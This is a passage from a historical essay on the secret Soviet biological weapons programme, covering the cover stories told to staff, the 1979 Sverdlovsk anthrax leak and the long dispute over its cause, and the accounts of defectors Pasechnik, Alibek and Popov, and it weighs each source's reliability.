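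The leadership also gave the growth of Soviet biology a public explanation. Unlike the secret edict of 1971, the 1974 edict on civilian biotechnology was public, so it offered an explanation to anyone who noticed new institutes or a sudden demand for geneticists. Besides providing cover, the 1974 edict allowed the new techniques to spread to civilian laboratories, which Zilinskas points out was bound to happen once the military had decided to acquire them.

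Even inside the government, officials avoided the word "biological", and Politburo papers refer instead to "Special Problems". Ferment was the code name for work on weapons against people, and Ekology for work on weapons against animals and plants. Institutes had post office box numbers for addresses, so a stray letter or an indiscreet typist would have revealed little.

Staff were told different stories depending on their clearance. The "open legend", as the slides call it, was that an institute did civilian research. Employees with more access were told a "closed legend", that the institute was secretly developing defences against germ weapons. Only those with "F clearance" were officially told that the work was offensive. Zilinskas compares this clearance to the American system for guarding intelligence secrets.

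The closed legend was the cleverest part of the deception. It explained the guards, the army officers and the dangerous germs, and it described work that the Convention permits. If a scientist began to doubt the civilian story, his superiors could tell him in strict confidence that he was right. He would then feel trusted but still not know the purpose of his work.

It is unclear how many people believed it. Domaradskij, a Biopreparat scientist, said that only someone with the milk still wet on his lips could have failed to understand what the work was for. Hindsight and his senior position may have made the purpose seem clearer than it was to others, but former employees who say they knew nothing have an obvious interest in saying so. His remark is probably truer of experienced scientists than of technicians.

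Scientists at the military institutes learned of the Convention, along with the claim that the Americans were breaking it, but Biopreparat's scientists say that nobody told them about it. *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported in 1975 that the Convention had entered into force, but it did not print Article I, which contains the ban, or Article II, which requires the destruction of stocks. Each institute also had two KGB departments, which handled security, kept the records and controlled all communications, so scientists had to go through them to exchange information with colleagues elsewhere.

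### Stepnogorsk

The Biopreparat plant at Stepnogorsk, in northern Kazakhstan, shows how these layers worked together. Its official name was the Progress Scientific and Production Base, which would have suited almost any enterprise in the Soviet microbiological industry. Under Biopreparat's rules, townspeople would have been told that the plant made civilian products, and mid-level staff that it did defensive research.

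Stepnogorsk took over the production work of the Sverdlovsk institute after an accident there in 1979. Work on anthrax weapons passed from a walled military compound to an organisation that was civilian on paper, four years after the Convention came into force. Historians estimate that the plant could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax spores in a ten-month cycle. One of its directors was an army colonel, Kanatjan Alibekov. He later became deputy head of Biopreparat, and in 1992 he moved to the United States, where he is known as Ken Alibek.

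The cover story could explain the plant's equipment, but not why a civilian enterprise needed a colonel in charge or so much capacity for a single germ. It worked best on people who saw the plant from outside or knew only one part of it.

### Who in the government knew

Leitenberg writes in the slides that only four people knew everything in 1990: Gorbachev, the defence minister Dmitri Yazov, the KGB chairman Vladimir Kryuchkov, and Lev Zaikov, the Central Committee secretary responsible for the arms industry. He presumes that the Military-Industrial Commission knew as well. The list must refer to the political leadership, since the generals of the Fifteenth Directorate knew what they were running. Other Politburo members knew something, because the Politburo had been discussing the destruction of the stocks since November 1986. But Leitenberg says that military officials habitually lied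 to Gorbachev and the Politburo, so even the best-informed politicians may have had some details wrong.

At least one senior health official had worked on biological weapons. Piotr Burgasov, a military microbiologist, was deputy health minister and the country's chief sanitary physician, roughly the equivalent of the American surgeon general, from 1965 to 1986. According to Zilinskas, he had earlier worked on turning a toxin into a weapon.

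The foreign ministry had to defend the Soviet record abroad without full access to the facts. Even the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had to make special efforts in 1990 to learn more before dealing with the Americans. His deputy, Viktor Karpov, argued with Yazov that January over how much to admit, and the foreign ministry gave way. Later that year the Military-Industrial Commission and Biopreparat drafted a reply to an American and British protest, and Alibekov brought it to Karpov. Karpov told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true," but he did not have the power to change it. More junior diplomats may well have believed the denials they delivered.

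### What the programme produced

Leitenberg reports that by 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents with their delivery systems. In a May 1990 memorandum to Gorbachev, Zaikov gave the number as 12 and said the defence ministry had them by 1985. Zilinskas lists 15 for the period after 1972, including four viruses that infect livestock. The totals differ partly because they refer to different dates, and perhaps because each writer defines a finished weapon differently.

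Seven of the 15 agents Zilinskas lists for the new programme already appear in his table for the years before 1972. Two decades of enormous spending added the other eight, four of them for use against animals. The count is a crude measure, because the new programme mainly aimed to alter known germs to defeat an enemy's medicines and defences. Even so, Leitenberg finds that virtually every direction of this research followed something already visible in the American programme before 1969.

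According to Leitenberg, the stockpiles in 1990 held only the older, unmodified germs. According to the slides, the second-generation agents were "tested and ready by 1990", but events then overtook the programme. If that is right, the scientists had largely done what Ovchinnikov promised, but too late for the army to use it. The Politburo had been planning since 1986 to get rid of the existing stocks, although the defence ministry and Biopreparat kept winning extensions.

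### Alibek's figures and the missile claim

The most dramatic figures for the programme's output come from Alibek. Some appear in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of scholarly reviews of a book on germ weapons. In her introduction, the Stanford sociologist Lynn Eden writes that the Soviet Union produced "hundreds of tons" of anthrax and scores of tons of smallpox and plague after signing the Convention. She cites a 1998 newspaper report on a defector's warnings. She also calls plague a virus, though a bacterium causes it. This error suggests that nobody checked the figures with much care.

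Leitenberg's own figure of thousands of tons refers to what the mobilisation plants could have begun to make once ordered to. His testimony gives no tonnage for the stocks. People can easily confuse capacity with stock when they repeat a claim. "Hundreds of tons" would fairly describe what Stepnogorsk could have made in a year of war, but it is much less certain that the Soviet Union ever stored that much.

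Alibek also claimed that in 1988 the Soviet Union was preparing to arm the SS-18 intercontinental missile with germs. The claim bears on what the programme was for, because the aircraft Leitenberg describes could not have reached most of the United States. Leitenberg rejects it. Alibek did not mention such a warhead when American officials debriefed him, and American intelligence does not believe it existed. According to the slides, work on one began in the 1970s but stalled and was never finished.

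American disbelief is weak evidence by itself, since Western agencies had badly underestimated the programme before 1989. Alibek's silence in the debriefings is harder to dismiss, because his questioners would have wanted to hear about a germ warhead that could reach American cities more than anything else. The best explanation is that the Soviet military once tried to build the weapon, and that Alibek or the officers who told him about it exaggerated how close it was to completion. His account of Biopreparat's organisation does not depend on this story and agrees much better with what others have said.

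### Did secrecy slow the science?

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that germ weapons are difficult, slow and expensive to develop, and that the results rarely match the investment. She interviewed former weapons scientists from both the Soviet and American programmes. She attributes the difficulty to tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people cannot fully write down and that others learn by working beside them. It matters especially in biology because living organisms change and respond to small differences in handling. Even with written instructions, a laboratory may fail to repeat another's results.

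Secrecy makes this worse. In an earlier article, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, she argued that covert programmes suffer most because hiding the work restricts the spread of knowledge. Soviet facilities lay far apart, and each had representatives of the KGB, the Party and the trade unions. Staff learned to follow the "correct" procedure, and some faked results. Able directors made progress, but their methods did not reach other institutes, so institutes had to learn the same lessons separately. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former production facility in Kazakhstan, likewise concludes that money, equipment and written recipes were not enough.

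In her reply to the roundtable reviewers, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley supports this with two comparisons. By the 1960s the Soviet programme had achieved about as much as the American one, despite starting some twenty years earlier. In its last two decades, with far more money and people, it failed to produce weapons from genetically engineered germs.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of secrecy. The Soviet programme had lost its early lead before the Convention made it illegal, at a time when Lysenko's followers controlled Soviet biology and Stalin's police had arrested many of the best microbiologists. That loss is better evidence of the damage done by the state's treatment of its scientists than of the damage done by hiding the programme from foreigners. The failure after 1972 is also less clear than she suggests. If Leitenberg's slides are right that altered agents were ready by 1990, then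 politics kept them out of the arsenal. Genetic engineering barely existed when the Convention opened for signature, and Soviet biologists started well behind, so eighteen years may not have been especially slow.

The American programme raises another difficulty, because it failed to make a weapon that the armed forces wanted even without the burdens of an illegal programme. As a review of the book for the Arms Control Association notes, the Americans worked before the Convention, in a more permissive environment. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reasonably blames low priority and poor coordination, but those problems can hold back a germ weapons programme whether or not it is illegal.

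In Eden and colleagues, the political scientist Jacques Hymans, one of her reviewers, asks how the Soviet programme accomplished anything if it was as badly organised as she describes. He suggests that its size and fragmentation may have helped, because scientists scattered among dozens of institutes could escape Moscow's attention. She answers that they were never autonomous, because every facility had watchers, and that South Africa's germ weapons programme failed even though its scientists were left alone. Her answer addresses the claim about autonomy, but it does not show how much better the Soviet programme would have done with less compartmentalisation.

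The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, was also secret, but it succeeded within a few years. Alexander Montgomery, another of the reviewers, credits Robert Oppenheimer, who directed its Los Alamos laboratory, with keeping bureaucracy to a minimum and bringing separate parts of the work together. A project can therefore be secret from the outside world and still do fast science if the people inside it can talk freely. The Soviet programme kept its work secret from outsiders and also kept its own scientists apart from one another. This limited what a defector could reveal, but it probably caused much of the delay that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes. Her case for how secrecy did damage is convincing, though nobody can say how many years secrecy added.

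Secrecy also kept out people who might have asked what the weapons were for. Leitenberg writes in the slides that the Fifteenth Directorate, the Military-Industrial Commission and two or three Central Committee officials set the policy, with no oversight from the rest of the government. The result was a huge capacity for research and production, with weak means of delivery and no known plan for using the weapons. He suggests this may have been a weapons programme "run amok". In the late 1960s, sceptics in the defence ministry had complained that the programme solved no problems, but after 1971 very few people knew enough about it to object.

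## What outsiders could see before 1989

Western governments had little chance of seeing through these cover stories, and for much of the 1970s they hardly tried. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, writes that once the Convention existed they closed intelligence desks, cut budgets, and moved or retired the people who understood germ weapons. In 1979 a senior British official still called the threat "nebulous". Davis, a British specialist, blames a habit of judging weapons by the size of the explosion, and Nixon's 1969 announcement, which left the impression that the American germ weapons had not worked. He was writing to win the subject more attention, so he may exaggerate the neglect, but American analysts certainly had little information to work with when the first real evidence reached them.

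### Photographs, factories and published research

Outsiders did suspect one site, the military institute at Sverdlovsk, an industrial city of 1.2 million people in the Urals. According to Paperless Archives' *Soviet Biological Weapons Sverdlovsk 1979 Accident*, a reseller's guide to declassified files, photo interpreters in the 1970s identified tall incinerator stacks, large cold stores, animal pens, sentries and double barbed-wire fences. The site looked rather like Fort Detrick in Maryland, where the United States had developed germ weapons.

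Each of these features also fitted lawful work. Any laboratory that infects animals has to burn the carcasses, vaccine makers need cold stores and test animals, and an army studying defences against anthrax will fence off the building. Even the likeness to Fort Detrick proved little, because by then the Americans were using it for cancer research and defensive work.

Factories were no easier to interpret, because the microbial industry that gave Biopreparat its cover was real. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986), a booklet for the American public, describes a Soviet industry that grew over a million tons of microbial protein a year for animal feed, more than any other country. Each ton saved the Soviet Union from having to buy about six tons of imported grain with hard currency. Published Soviet research on infection also had both peaceful and military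 uses, and the agency's director conceded in his foreword that peaceful and military studies of disease were "virtually indistinguishable".

The agency nevertheless concluded that the Soviet Union was developing and producing germ weapons, chiefly because the effort was larger than any defensive purpose could justify. This was correct, but it depended on a judgement about how large a defensive programme could reasonably be, which outsiders had to take on trust. The agency also attributed much of the programme to the wrong organisations. It gave the army's Chemical Troops the leading role and described the production sites as belonging to the defence ministry. Its chapter on the programme's organisation does not mention Biopreparat, which had existed for more than a decade. The agency may have kept some of what it knew out of a public booklet, but the civilian disguise still seems to have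 worked.

### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk. Spores had escaped from a military institute known as Compound 19, and the wind had carried them across the southern edge of the city. Outsiders took fifteen years to demonstrate this.

Local doctors did not know at first what they were treating. Surgeons operated on the first two patients for a suspected intestinal blockage, and laboratory tests did not confirm anthrax until 10 or 11 April. The authorities then sent most suspected cases to a single hospital. Fire brigades washed walls and trees in the worst-affected district, police shot stray dogs, and clinics vaccinated about four-fifths of the 59,000 adults they considered eligible. Posters warned people against uninspected meat. The KGB later confiscated the hospital records.

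The first rumours reached the West that October, through a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with ties to Soviet emigrants. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, summarise the declassified American papers that followed. An emigrant had reported 40 to 60 deaths after an accident at a germ warfare institute. The CIA's analysts thought it would be surprising if the Soviets were handling an agent without an effective vaccine or antidote, and found too little evidence to blame unlawful storage of weapons material.

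Early in 1980 the same newspaper reported an explosion at a secret military site. American analysts re-examined satellite photographs and signal intercepts from the previous spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov. But other informants spoke of a gas explosion or an accident at a chemical factory, and estimates of the dead went as high as 2,000. The emigrant's original figure was closer to the truth than most later estimates. As late as 1986, the Defense Intelligence Agency said publicly that there might have been 1,000 or more cases.

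### The American inquiry of March 1980

By March 1980, in the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, the American agencies had attributed the deaths to an accident at the military institute and found a "high probability" that an active germ warfare programme continued there. They argued that so many victims implied more of the agent than any peaceful purpose required. The State Department accepted that the accident involved weapons stocks, but dissented in part because it saw no adequate evidence that the institute was still producing them.

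The United States raised the matter in Moscow on 17 March, under the consultation provision in Article V of the Convention. The parties were then holding their first Review Conference in Geneva, due to end on 21 March. Within about a day, a State Department spokesman had spoken of "disturbing indications" of a breach and the story was in the newspapers. Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?* introduced the affair as another case of the Carter administration overreacting and sending conflicting signals.

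The Soviet Union answered on 20 March, and the State Department's *Soviet Reply to Démarche on Sverdlovsk BW Incident* (1980) contains the American embassy's translation. The foreign ministry confirmed an outbreak of anthrax but said it was ordinary and natural. It said people had fallen ill after eating meat from cattle that traders had sold without veterinary checks. It denied that there had been a quarantine or that the matter had any bearing on the Convention, and it accused someone of wanting to "cast a shadow" on the treaty under an invented pretext. The embassy replied that the United States had to raise the evidence before the conference ended. Raising it then was reasonable, but the timing and the publicity made it easier for Moscow to treat a factual question as propaganda.

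Washington then asked for confidential talks between medical and veterinary specialists, but got no satisfactory reply. The Review Conference agreed on the idea of expert meetings for such disputes, but according to The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022), the parties worked out the procedure only at the conferences of 1986 and 1991. In about 1982, American officials studied the legal basis for formal charges. They did not use Article VI to take the case to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

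The CIA also asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned for a ban on germ weapons, to review its evidence, and he was sceptical. The agencies believed that inhaled spores killed people within days. To explain why deaths continued for nearly two months, they supposed that the later victims had eaten meat from animals infected by the same cloud. Meselson pointed out that their sources, mostly second-hand reports from Soviet doctors, described no intestinal anthrax. If the sources had missed such cases, he doubted how far anyone could rely on them.

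An American professor who was working in Sverdlovsk that April also told Meselson that he had noticed nothing unusual. This was almost certainly Donald Ellis of Northwestern University, who arrived in the middle of the month. His impression was weak evidence, because Soviet doctors later reported that 74 of the 96 patients had reached hospital by 15 April.

### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, made a second accusation. Refugees from Laos and Cambodia had described a yellow substance falling from aircraft, and American officials believed it contained poisons made by moulds. A CIA estimate of February 1982 concluded that the Soviet Union had developed these toxins and supplied them to Laotian and Vietnamese forces, and that thousands of people had died since at least 1976.

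Meselson and other scientists examined the yellow spots presented as physical evidence of "yellow rain" and concluded that they were the droppings of wild honeybees. Wampler and Blanton write that the charge was eventually found to be unsubstantiated. The Defense Intelligence Agency was still repeating it in 1986, near the front of its booklet about the germ programme.

This mattered for Sverdlovsk because the Reagan administration had linked the two cases, discussing them in the same legal memorandum and presenting them as parts of one pattern. A report to Congress held by the Reagan Library (1987) restates the finding that Moscow had violated the Convention, in a list that also covers agreements on missiles, nuclear tests and European security. The finding on germ weapons was right. But a sceptical reader knew that the anthrax and toxin charges came from the same agencies and could not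 inspect the secret sources for either, so once one charge looked wrong, it was natural to doubt the other.

The harm this did is hard to measure. Wampler and Blanton think the failure of the toxin charge probably strengthened the doubts about Sverdlovsk that Meselson had already voiced in 1980. His opinion carried the most weight of any scientist's in the dispute, so anything that hardened his scepticism helped Moscow. Soviet officials had been saying since March 1980 that the Americans invented pretexts, and now they could point to an example.

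### The scientists who found the meat story plausible

In August 1986 the Soviet health ministry invited Meselson to Moscow, where four physicians who had worked on the outbreak answered his questions for three days. His notes, *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson, 1986), give a much fuller account than the foreign ministry had.

The physicians told him that anthrax was common among animals in the region, with 156 known outbreaks between 1949 and 1978. By their account, fodder was short after the wet summer of 1978, and the authorities let private owners buy a feed supplement made from slaughterhouse waste. A plant at Aramil, southeast of the city, failed to sterilise one 29-ton lot properly. Owners bought it between 25 and 29 March, their animals sickened, and some owners slaughtered the animals and sold the meat illegally. Of 96 human patients, 79 had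 the intestinal form, and 64 of those died. The other 17 had the skin form, and all survived. Laboratory tests had supposedly found the same strain in the feed, the meat and the victims.

The Soviet story about the meat was plausible because it had dates, a culprit and a mechanism that had caused outbreaks elsewhere. It also made Soviet officials look incompetent, so it sounded less like propaganda. Meselson received a copy of an official report dated May 1979 and original posters warning against the meat, but he had no samples to test and could not visit the city.

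Some details, though not conclusive, might have worried him more than they did. The physicians thought hundreds or even thousands of people had eaten infected meat, yet no two patients came from the same household, and only one was a child. They showed him autopsy photographs that included blackened lymph nodes around the lungs, but insisted the lungs themselves were undamaged. American officials who heard his account that September complained that he had not pursued "tough questions".

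In April 1988 three senior Soviet health officials presented their government's explanation of the 1979 anthrax outbreak in the United States. *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak* (Einsel, 1988), an intelligence memorandum, lists a public meeting at the National Academy of Sciences and further sessions at Johns Hopkins and Harvard. The most senior visitor was Piotr Burgasov, a retired deputy health minister who had worked on weapons. Meselson called the explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. He and the colleagues who attended the meetings wanted more data from autopsies and on the spread of cases. The CIA titled its review of the visit "The Deception Continues". Its analysts were particularly unimpressed by the claim that most victims were men because the head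 of a household got the largest portion of meat.

### The voluntary declarations

The second Review Conference met in Geneva in September 1986. Sixty-three of the 103 parties attended, according to *Second treaty review conference calls for measures to strengthen biological weapons ban*, and they adopted the final declaration by consensus, so Moscow could accept every measure in it. A paper published by UNIDIR (1991), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the Soviet and American roles as leading and constructive. The parties agreed to exchange information on their highest-security laboratories and on centres for biological defence, to report unusual outbreaks of disease, and to encourage scientists to publish their work and meet one another. These were political promises that gave no one the right to check the information others provided.

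The Soviet Union sent its first declaration to the UN in October 1987. The State Department's *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (1988), a cable to the Moscow embassy, notes that the declaration included two military institutes for biological defence. One was an institute of military medicine in Leningrad, and the other was an institute of microbiology with facilities at Kirov, Sverdlovsk, Zagorsk and Aralsk. The army's germ weapons institutes were at Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk, and Aralsk was a port on the sea around the army's test island. Moscow had therefore given the UN the true locations but falsely described the work as defensive, which was in effect the closed legend that Biopreparat's managers told their staff.

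Even this declaration was progress, since a year earlier the Defense Intelligence Agency had complained that the Soviets had never acknowledged that the Sverdlovsk institute existed. But the declaration gave only street addresses, and in July 1988 the Americans had to ask whether the Sverdlovsk site was in or near Compound 19. The Soviets answered in August and corrected their answer in December. The State Department's *Demarche to Soviets on the Biological Weapons Convention* (1989) shows that American officials were still seeking clarification about the site in May of that year. The Soviets had meanwhile asked for details of every laboratory with a Pentagon contract for biological defence. The Americans suggested starting with an exchange of lists of published papers, which was unlikely to expose a weapons programme.

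In the breach condition, p is the chance of being caught. The exchange shows that "caught" should mean exposed by evidence that would persuade neutral governments and independent scientists. American agencies had believed since 1980 that the Soviet Union was cheating, and they said so publicly, so p would have been close to 1 if a rival government's suspicion were enough. Soviet leaders had to fear more persuasive evidence, which nine years of questions had not produced.

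### Yeltsin's admission and the map of the victims

The Soviet press began to question the meat story in 1990. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, told President George Bush in February 1992 that the American accusations were correct. In May he said in an interview that the KGB had admitted that "our military development was the cause". Asked why he had kept quiet for so long, he said nobody had asked him. His statement carried weight because it embarrassed the Russian state, but he was repeating what the KGB had told him, and he published no evidence. The chairman of the committee he had set up to oversee disarmament soon said he doubted that the infection had come from the military site.

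Yeltsin's government let Meselson bring a team to the city in June 1992 and again in August 1993. Olga Yampolskaya, one of the physicians who had briefed him in Moscow, joined as a co-author. Because the hospital records had been confiscated, the team reconstructed the outbreak from other sources in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994). They started from a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families, checked it against gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead. They removed three people whose tissue samples did not support the diagnosis and added one unidentified man, leaving 66 deaths. They also traced 11 survivors.

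The team next worked out where people had been when they were infected. Nine patients lived and worked well away from the others, but five of them had attended army reserve classes at Compound 32, a base next to Compound 19. The classes began on the morning of Monday 2 April, and the reservists went home each evening, so they must have breathed in the spores during the day that week. The team had both home and work addresses for 66 patients, some of them survivors, and plotted where each had probably been during the day. Fifty-seven fell in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern city limit. Three more lived inside it, bringing the total to 60 of 66.

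Weather records from the city's airport supplied the date. Between the reservists' arrival and the first recorded illness, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2 per cent of readings showed a wind from that direction.

Livestock had also died of anthrax in six villages beyond the city, all on the line that extended the axis of the strip. The farthest village, Abramovo, was 50 kilometres from Compound 19 and lost seven sheep and a cow, the first two sheep on 5 April. Villagers there remembered no human cases. Soviet documents mentioned two earlier animal deaths, but the team found no confirmed diagnosis in animals before 5 April, and the first person had fallen ill the day before. If tainted meat had caused the outbreak, the animals should have sickened first. Sales of tainted feed would not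 explain why the sick people and animals were along the path the wind took on a single day.

Russian pathologists published autopsy evidence confirming that the victims had inhaled the spores. The long run of deaths had misled both sides, but a single exposure could explain it. Older experiments on monkeys had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for weeks, so people could die up to 43 days after inhaling them. The American agencies had not needed to assume a second wave of victims poisoned by meat. They had also been wrong to infer a weapons accident from the army's control of the emergency, because the team found that soldiers took little or no part in the medical response. The agencies reached the right conclusion partly from bad evidence, and Meselson had some reason to doubt their sources early on.

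The Russian defence ministry did not accept the findings. In 1998 Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev objected that people had fallen ill 50 kilometres away while nobody at the base did. Both claims conflict with the study. The victims at that distance were sheep and a cow, and the compensation list included five residents of Compound 19. His stronger point was that foreign experts had found four strains of anthrax in the victims. This is evidence against a single bomb filled with one culture, but not much against a leak from an institute that may have kept several strains.

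The Moscow Times' *Anthrax probe points to military lab* quotes Meselson calling the result "definitive proof". The result proved where the spores came from, but the team said nobody yet knew what work had been going on in the compound or what had released them. A leak alone does not reveal a weapons programme. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026) count 70 reported laboratory escapes since 1901 in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, and their case studies include vaccine production.

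The amount released might have settled the question, since a defensive laboratory would have little reason to handle anthrax by the kilogram. But Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram had escaped, while the Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated up to 10 kilograms, at least ten thousand times as much. William Patrick, a veteran of the old American weapons programme, said he and other experts "hooted" at the low estimate. Yevstigneyev maintained that the institute had held only a few ampoules of anthrax in 1979, for testing vaccines, and outsiders could not disprove this from a map of the victims.

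## What the defectors revealed

The map showed where the Sverdlovsk anthrax had come from, but not what anyone in the compound had been doing with it. People who had worked in the Soviet programme could describe such work, and several had moved to the West by the time Meselson's team published its study. The first senior defector was Vladimir Pasechnik, director of Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad. *The Elephant in the Room* (Davis, 2014), written testimony to the US Congress, dates his arrival in Britain to October 1989. Davis covered germ weapons for Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff and helped to question Pasechnik.

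### Pasechnik's journey to Britain

Pasechnik was a polymer scientist who had hoped to develop new antibiotics. In 1974 a general from the defence ministry invited him to set up an institute, with as much money as he needed for Western equipment. The institute opened in 1981 with about 400 staff and worked on plague. Pasechnik said he had expected to run a civilian vaccine laboratory, and that it took him another two years to understand that he had joined a vast weapons programme.

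By the mid-1980s he was unhappy in his post, but the authorities had never let him travel abroad. In 1989 they rewarded him with a trip to France to sign a contract with a maker of laboratory equipment. He went to the British embassy in Paris instead and asked for asylum. Officials checked his identity and flew him to England within hours. The British government kept him out of public view until at least 1993.

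Pasechnik told his British handlers, "I couldn't sleep at night, thinking about what we were doing." That is at least believable, since he gave up a directorship and a generous budget, although a defector has good reason to claim a troubled conscience and nobody can check it. It is harder to believe that he suspected nothing until the early 1980s, because a general had recruited him and Domaradskij thought any scientist could have guessed what the work was for.

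### What he described

In Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis*, an interview for an American television documentary, Davis recalls that his heart sank when his superior handed him the first report. British analysts had been debating whether any Soviet germ weapons would be tactical, for use on the battlefield, or strategic, able to decide a whole war. The report pointed to a strategic programme involving plague and smallpox, which spread from person to person and could be used against large civilian populations. Davis and colleagues from other departments questioned Pasechnik for several months, and the British brought in the Americans early on.

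In his 1999 article, Davis describes an organisation of 52 sites with at least 50,000 employees at its height. Some sites built growth vessels or test chambers, or served as workshops, garages and cover, and never handled germs. Managers sometimes gave the same project to several institutes to see which would have the best idea. Biopreparat probably cost at least 1.5 billion roubles in its first fifteen years, a large sum for biology but modest compared with the cost of nuclear weapons. The defence ministry's own biological weapons sites probably employed another 15,000 people.

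According to Davis, the programme's leaders also expected arms inspectors to gain more access to sovereign states over time, so they wanted small, mobile production units that inspectors could not identify. If he is right, they were looking for ways to keep the chance of being caught (p in the breach condition) low even under a stricter treaty.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from Pasechnik, because by 1999 Davis had other informants, including Alibek, and he seldom says which of them told him what. Wright's *Guardian* obituary, *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001), gives a simpler version of what Pasechnik revealed. It describes a network of secret laboratories, disguised as a commercial organisation, with several thousand scientists and technicians. The figure of 50,000 probably covers everyone on the payroll.

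Davis writes that the army had a plan for using each germ it had accepted, with some meant for the battlefield, some for the enemy's rear and the contagious ones for cities. Zilinskas, however, states that the Soviet Union did not develop tactical germ weapons. None of the scientists Zilinskas interviewed had the clearance to know the army's plans, and a Biopreparat director is unlikely to have known them either. Davis would have needed a military source, and he does not name one.

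### Why analysts had doubted it

Davis told Frontline that by the mid-to-late 1980s he and his colleagues firmly believed that the Soviet Union had a substantial secret programme. They knew "quite a lot of the bones" but had little detail about weapons. They had trouble persuading other people, partly because academic critics had attacked the intelligence agencies over Sverdlovsk and yellow rain. Officials also wanted to be very sure before accusing a superpower of breaking a treaty.

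Some doubters reasoned that the Soviet Union would not waste money on weapons that the Americans had given up as useless. Davis calls the premise completely untrue and says that Nixon dismantled a highly successful programme at its peak. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has a much lower opinion of the American programme. The doubters' argument was weak either way, because Soviet leaders might have wanted a weapon that the Americans had rejected. Davis's account of the doubters is one-sided, since he argued against them at the time and events proved him right.

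### The visit of January 1991

Western governments were able to test Pasechnik's account in January 1991, when Moscow admitted a small American and British team that included Davis. The team spent two weeks visiting four nominally civilian sites: one in Leningrad, two south of Moscow at Lyubuchany and Obolensk, and one at Koltsovo in Siberia. The hosts knew the route well in advance. Davis told Frontline that they had cleaned the buildings, prepared cover stories and filled the timetable with speeches. They banned video and insisted on taking any photographs themselves.

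At Obolensk, the visitors reached a large six-sided steel chamber with no working light. Davis asked for a light, and the hosts said that the bulb was missing or the switch was broken. When a colleague passed him a small torch, a Soviet official seized his hand and held on for several minutes, apparently believing the torch was a secret sampling device. The inner door of the chamber was badly dented. Davis suggested that explosions had caused the dents, as they would in tests of germ bombs. The hosts said workmen had hammered the door because it did not fit properly.

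At Koltsovo, the team asked whether the institute had smallpox. The Soviet Union was allowed to keep samples of the virus, but its official collection was in Moscow. The hosts said there was none at Koltsovo, though they had mentioned research on the DNA of a smallpox strain. They then halted the tour and kept the visitors in a room for about an hour. Davis assumed the hosts were phoning their superiors for instructions. He also saw elaborate test chambers of the kind that weapons work would require.

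A country developing defences might also release germs in a sealed chamber to test masks or detectors, so the chambers alone do not prove an offensive purpose. Davis concedes that anyone can claim scientific curiosity, and says the scale of the work persuaded him. The Defense Intelligence Agency had also argued from scale in 1986, without inspecting the sites. The case was stronger by 1991, because the visitors had expected to find particular equipment in particular buildings and had found it. But they were convinced before they arrived, and much of this account comes from Davis alone.

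### Alibek and Popov

Alibek, who had once run the Stepnogorsk plant, outranked Pasechnik. He was Biopreparat's first deputy director from 1988 to 1992, according to Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, and he had helped prepare Soviet sites for the foreign inspectors. In December 1991 he joined a Soviet delegation that toured former American weapons facilities. He later said the tour confirmed his suspicion that the United States had no offensive programme. In January 1992 he resigned from the army and Biopreparat in protest at the continuing weapons work, and that October he and his family moved to the United States.

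Davis's recollections make this story more plausible. He told Frontline that the Soviet visitors saw equipment that was rusting or ripped out, and that some of them were clearly convinced. Others seem to have argued back home that the Americans could restart their programme within months. Alibek had heard for years that he was helping his country match an American arsenal, so the sight of derelict buildings could well have changed his mind.

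Ken Alibek knew far more than Pasechnik about how the programme fitted together. His 1999 memoir, *Biohazard*, includes a map of the Soviet installations and a chart of the whole system. Some of his stories make him look good and are hard to check. By his account, he drafted an order for Gorbachev in 1990 that would end Biopreparat's weapons work, but someone secretly added a paragraph requiring the organisation to stay ready to resume production.

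Alibek is less reliable on matters outside his experience. *Russia Biological Overview*, by the American research organisation NTI, cites his suspicion that Soviet forces deliberately started a devastating outbreak of the disease tularaemia at Stalingrad during the Second World War. Leitenberg rejects this, and Alibek, born in 1950, had no direct knowledge of it. Alibek also said there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, but no biological weapons turned up in Iraq. In the United States he worked as a consultant on defence against biological weapons, so he had a commercial interest in people taking the threat seriously. This is a reason to look for a second source, though not evidence that he lied.

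Sergei Popov, a biochemist, left for Britain in 1992 and later settled in the United States. He had worked at Koltsovo from 1976 to 1986 and then at Obolensk. He knew less about policy than the two directors but more about the daily research. He described Bonfire, a project to develop germs that antibiotics could not kill, and Factor, a project to develop germs that were hardier or caused unfamiliar illnesses.

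### How well their claims have held up

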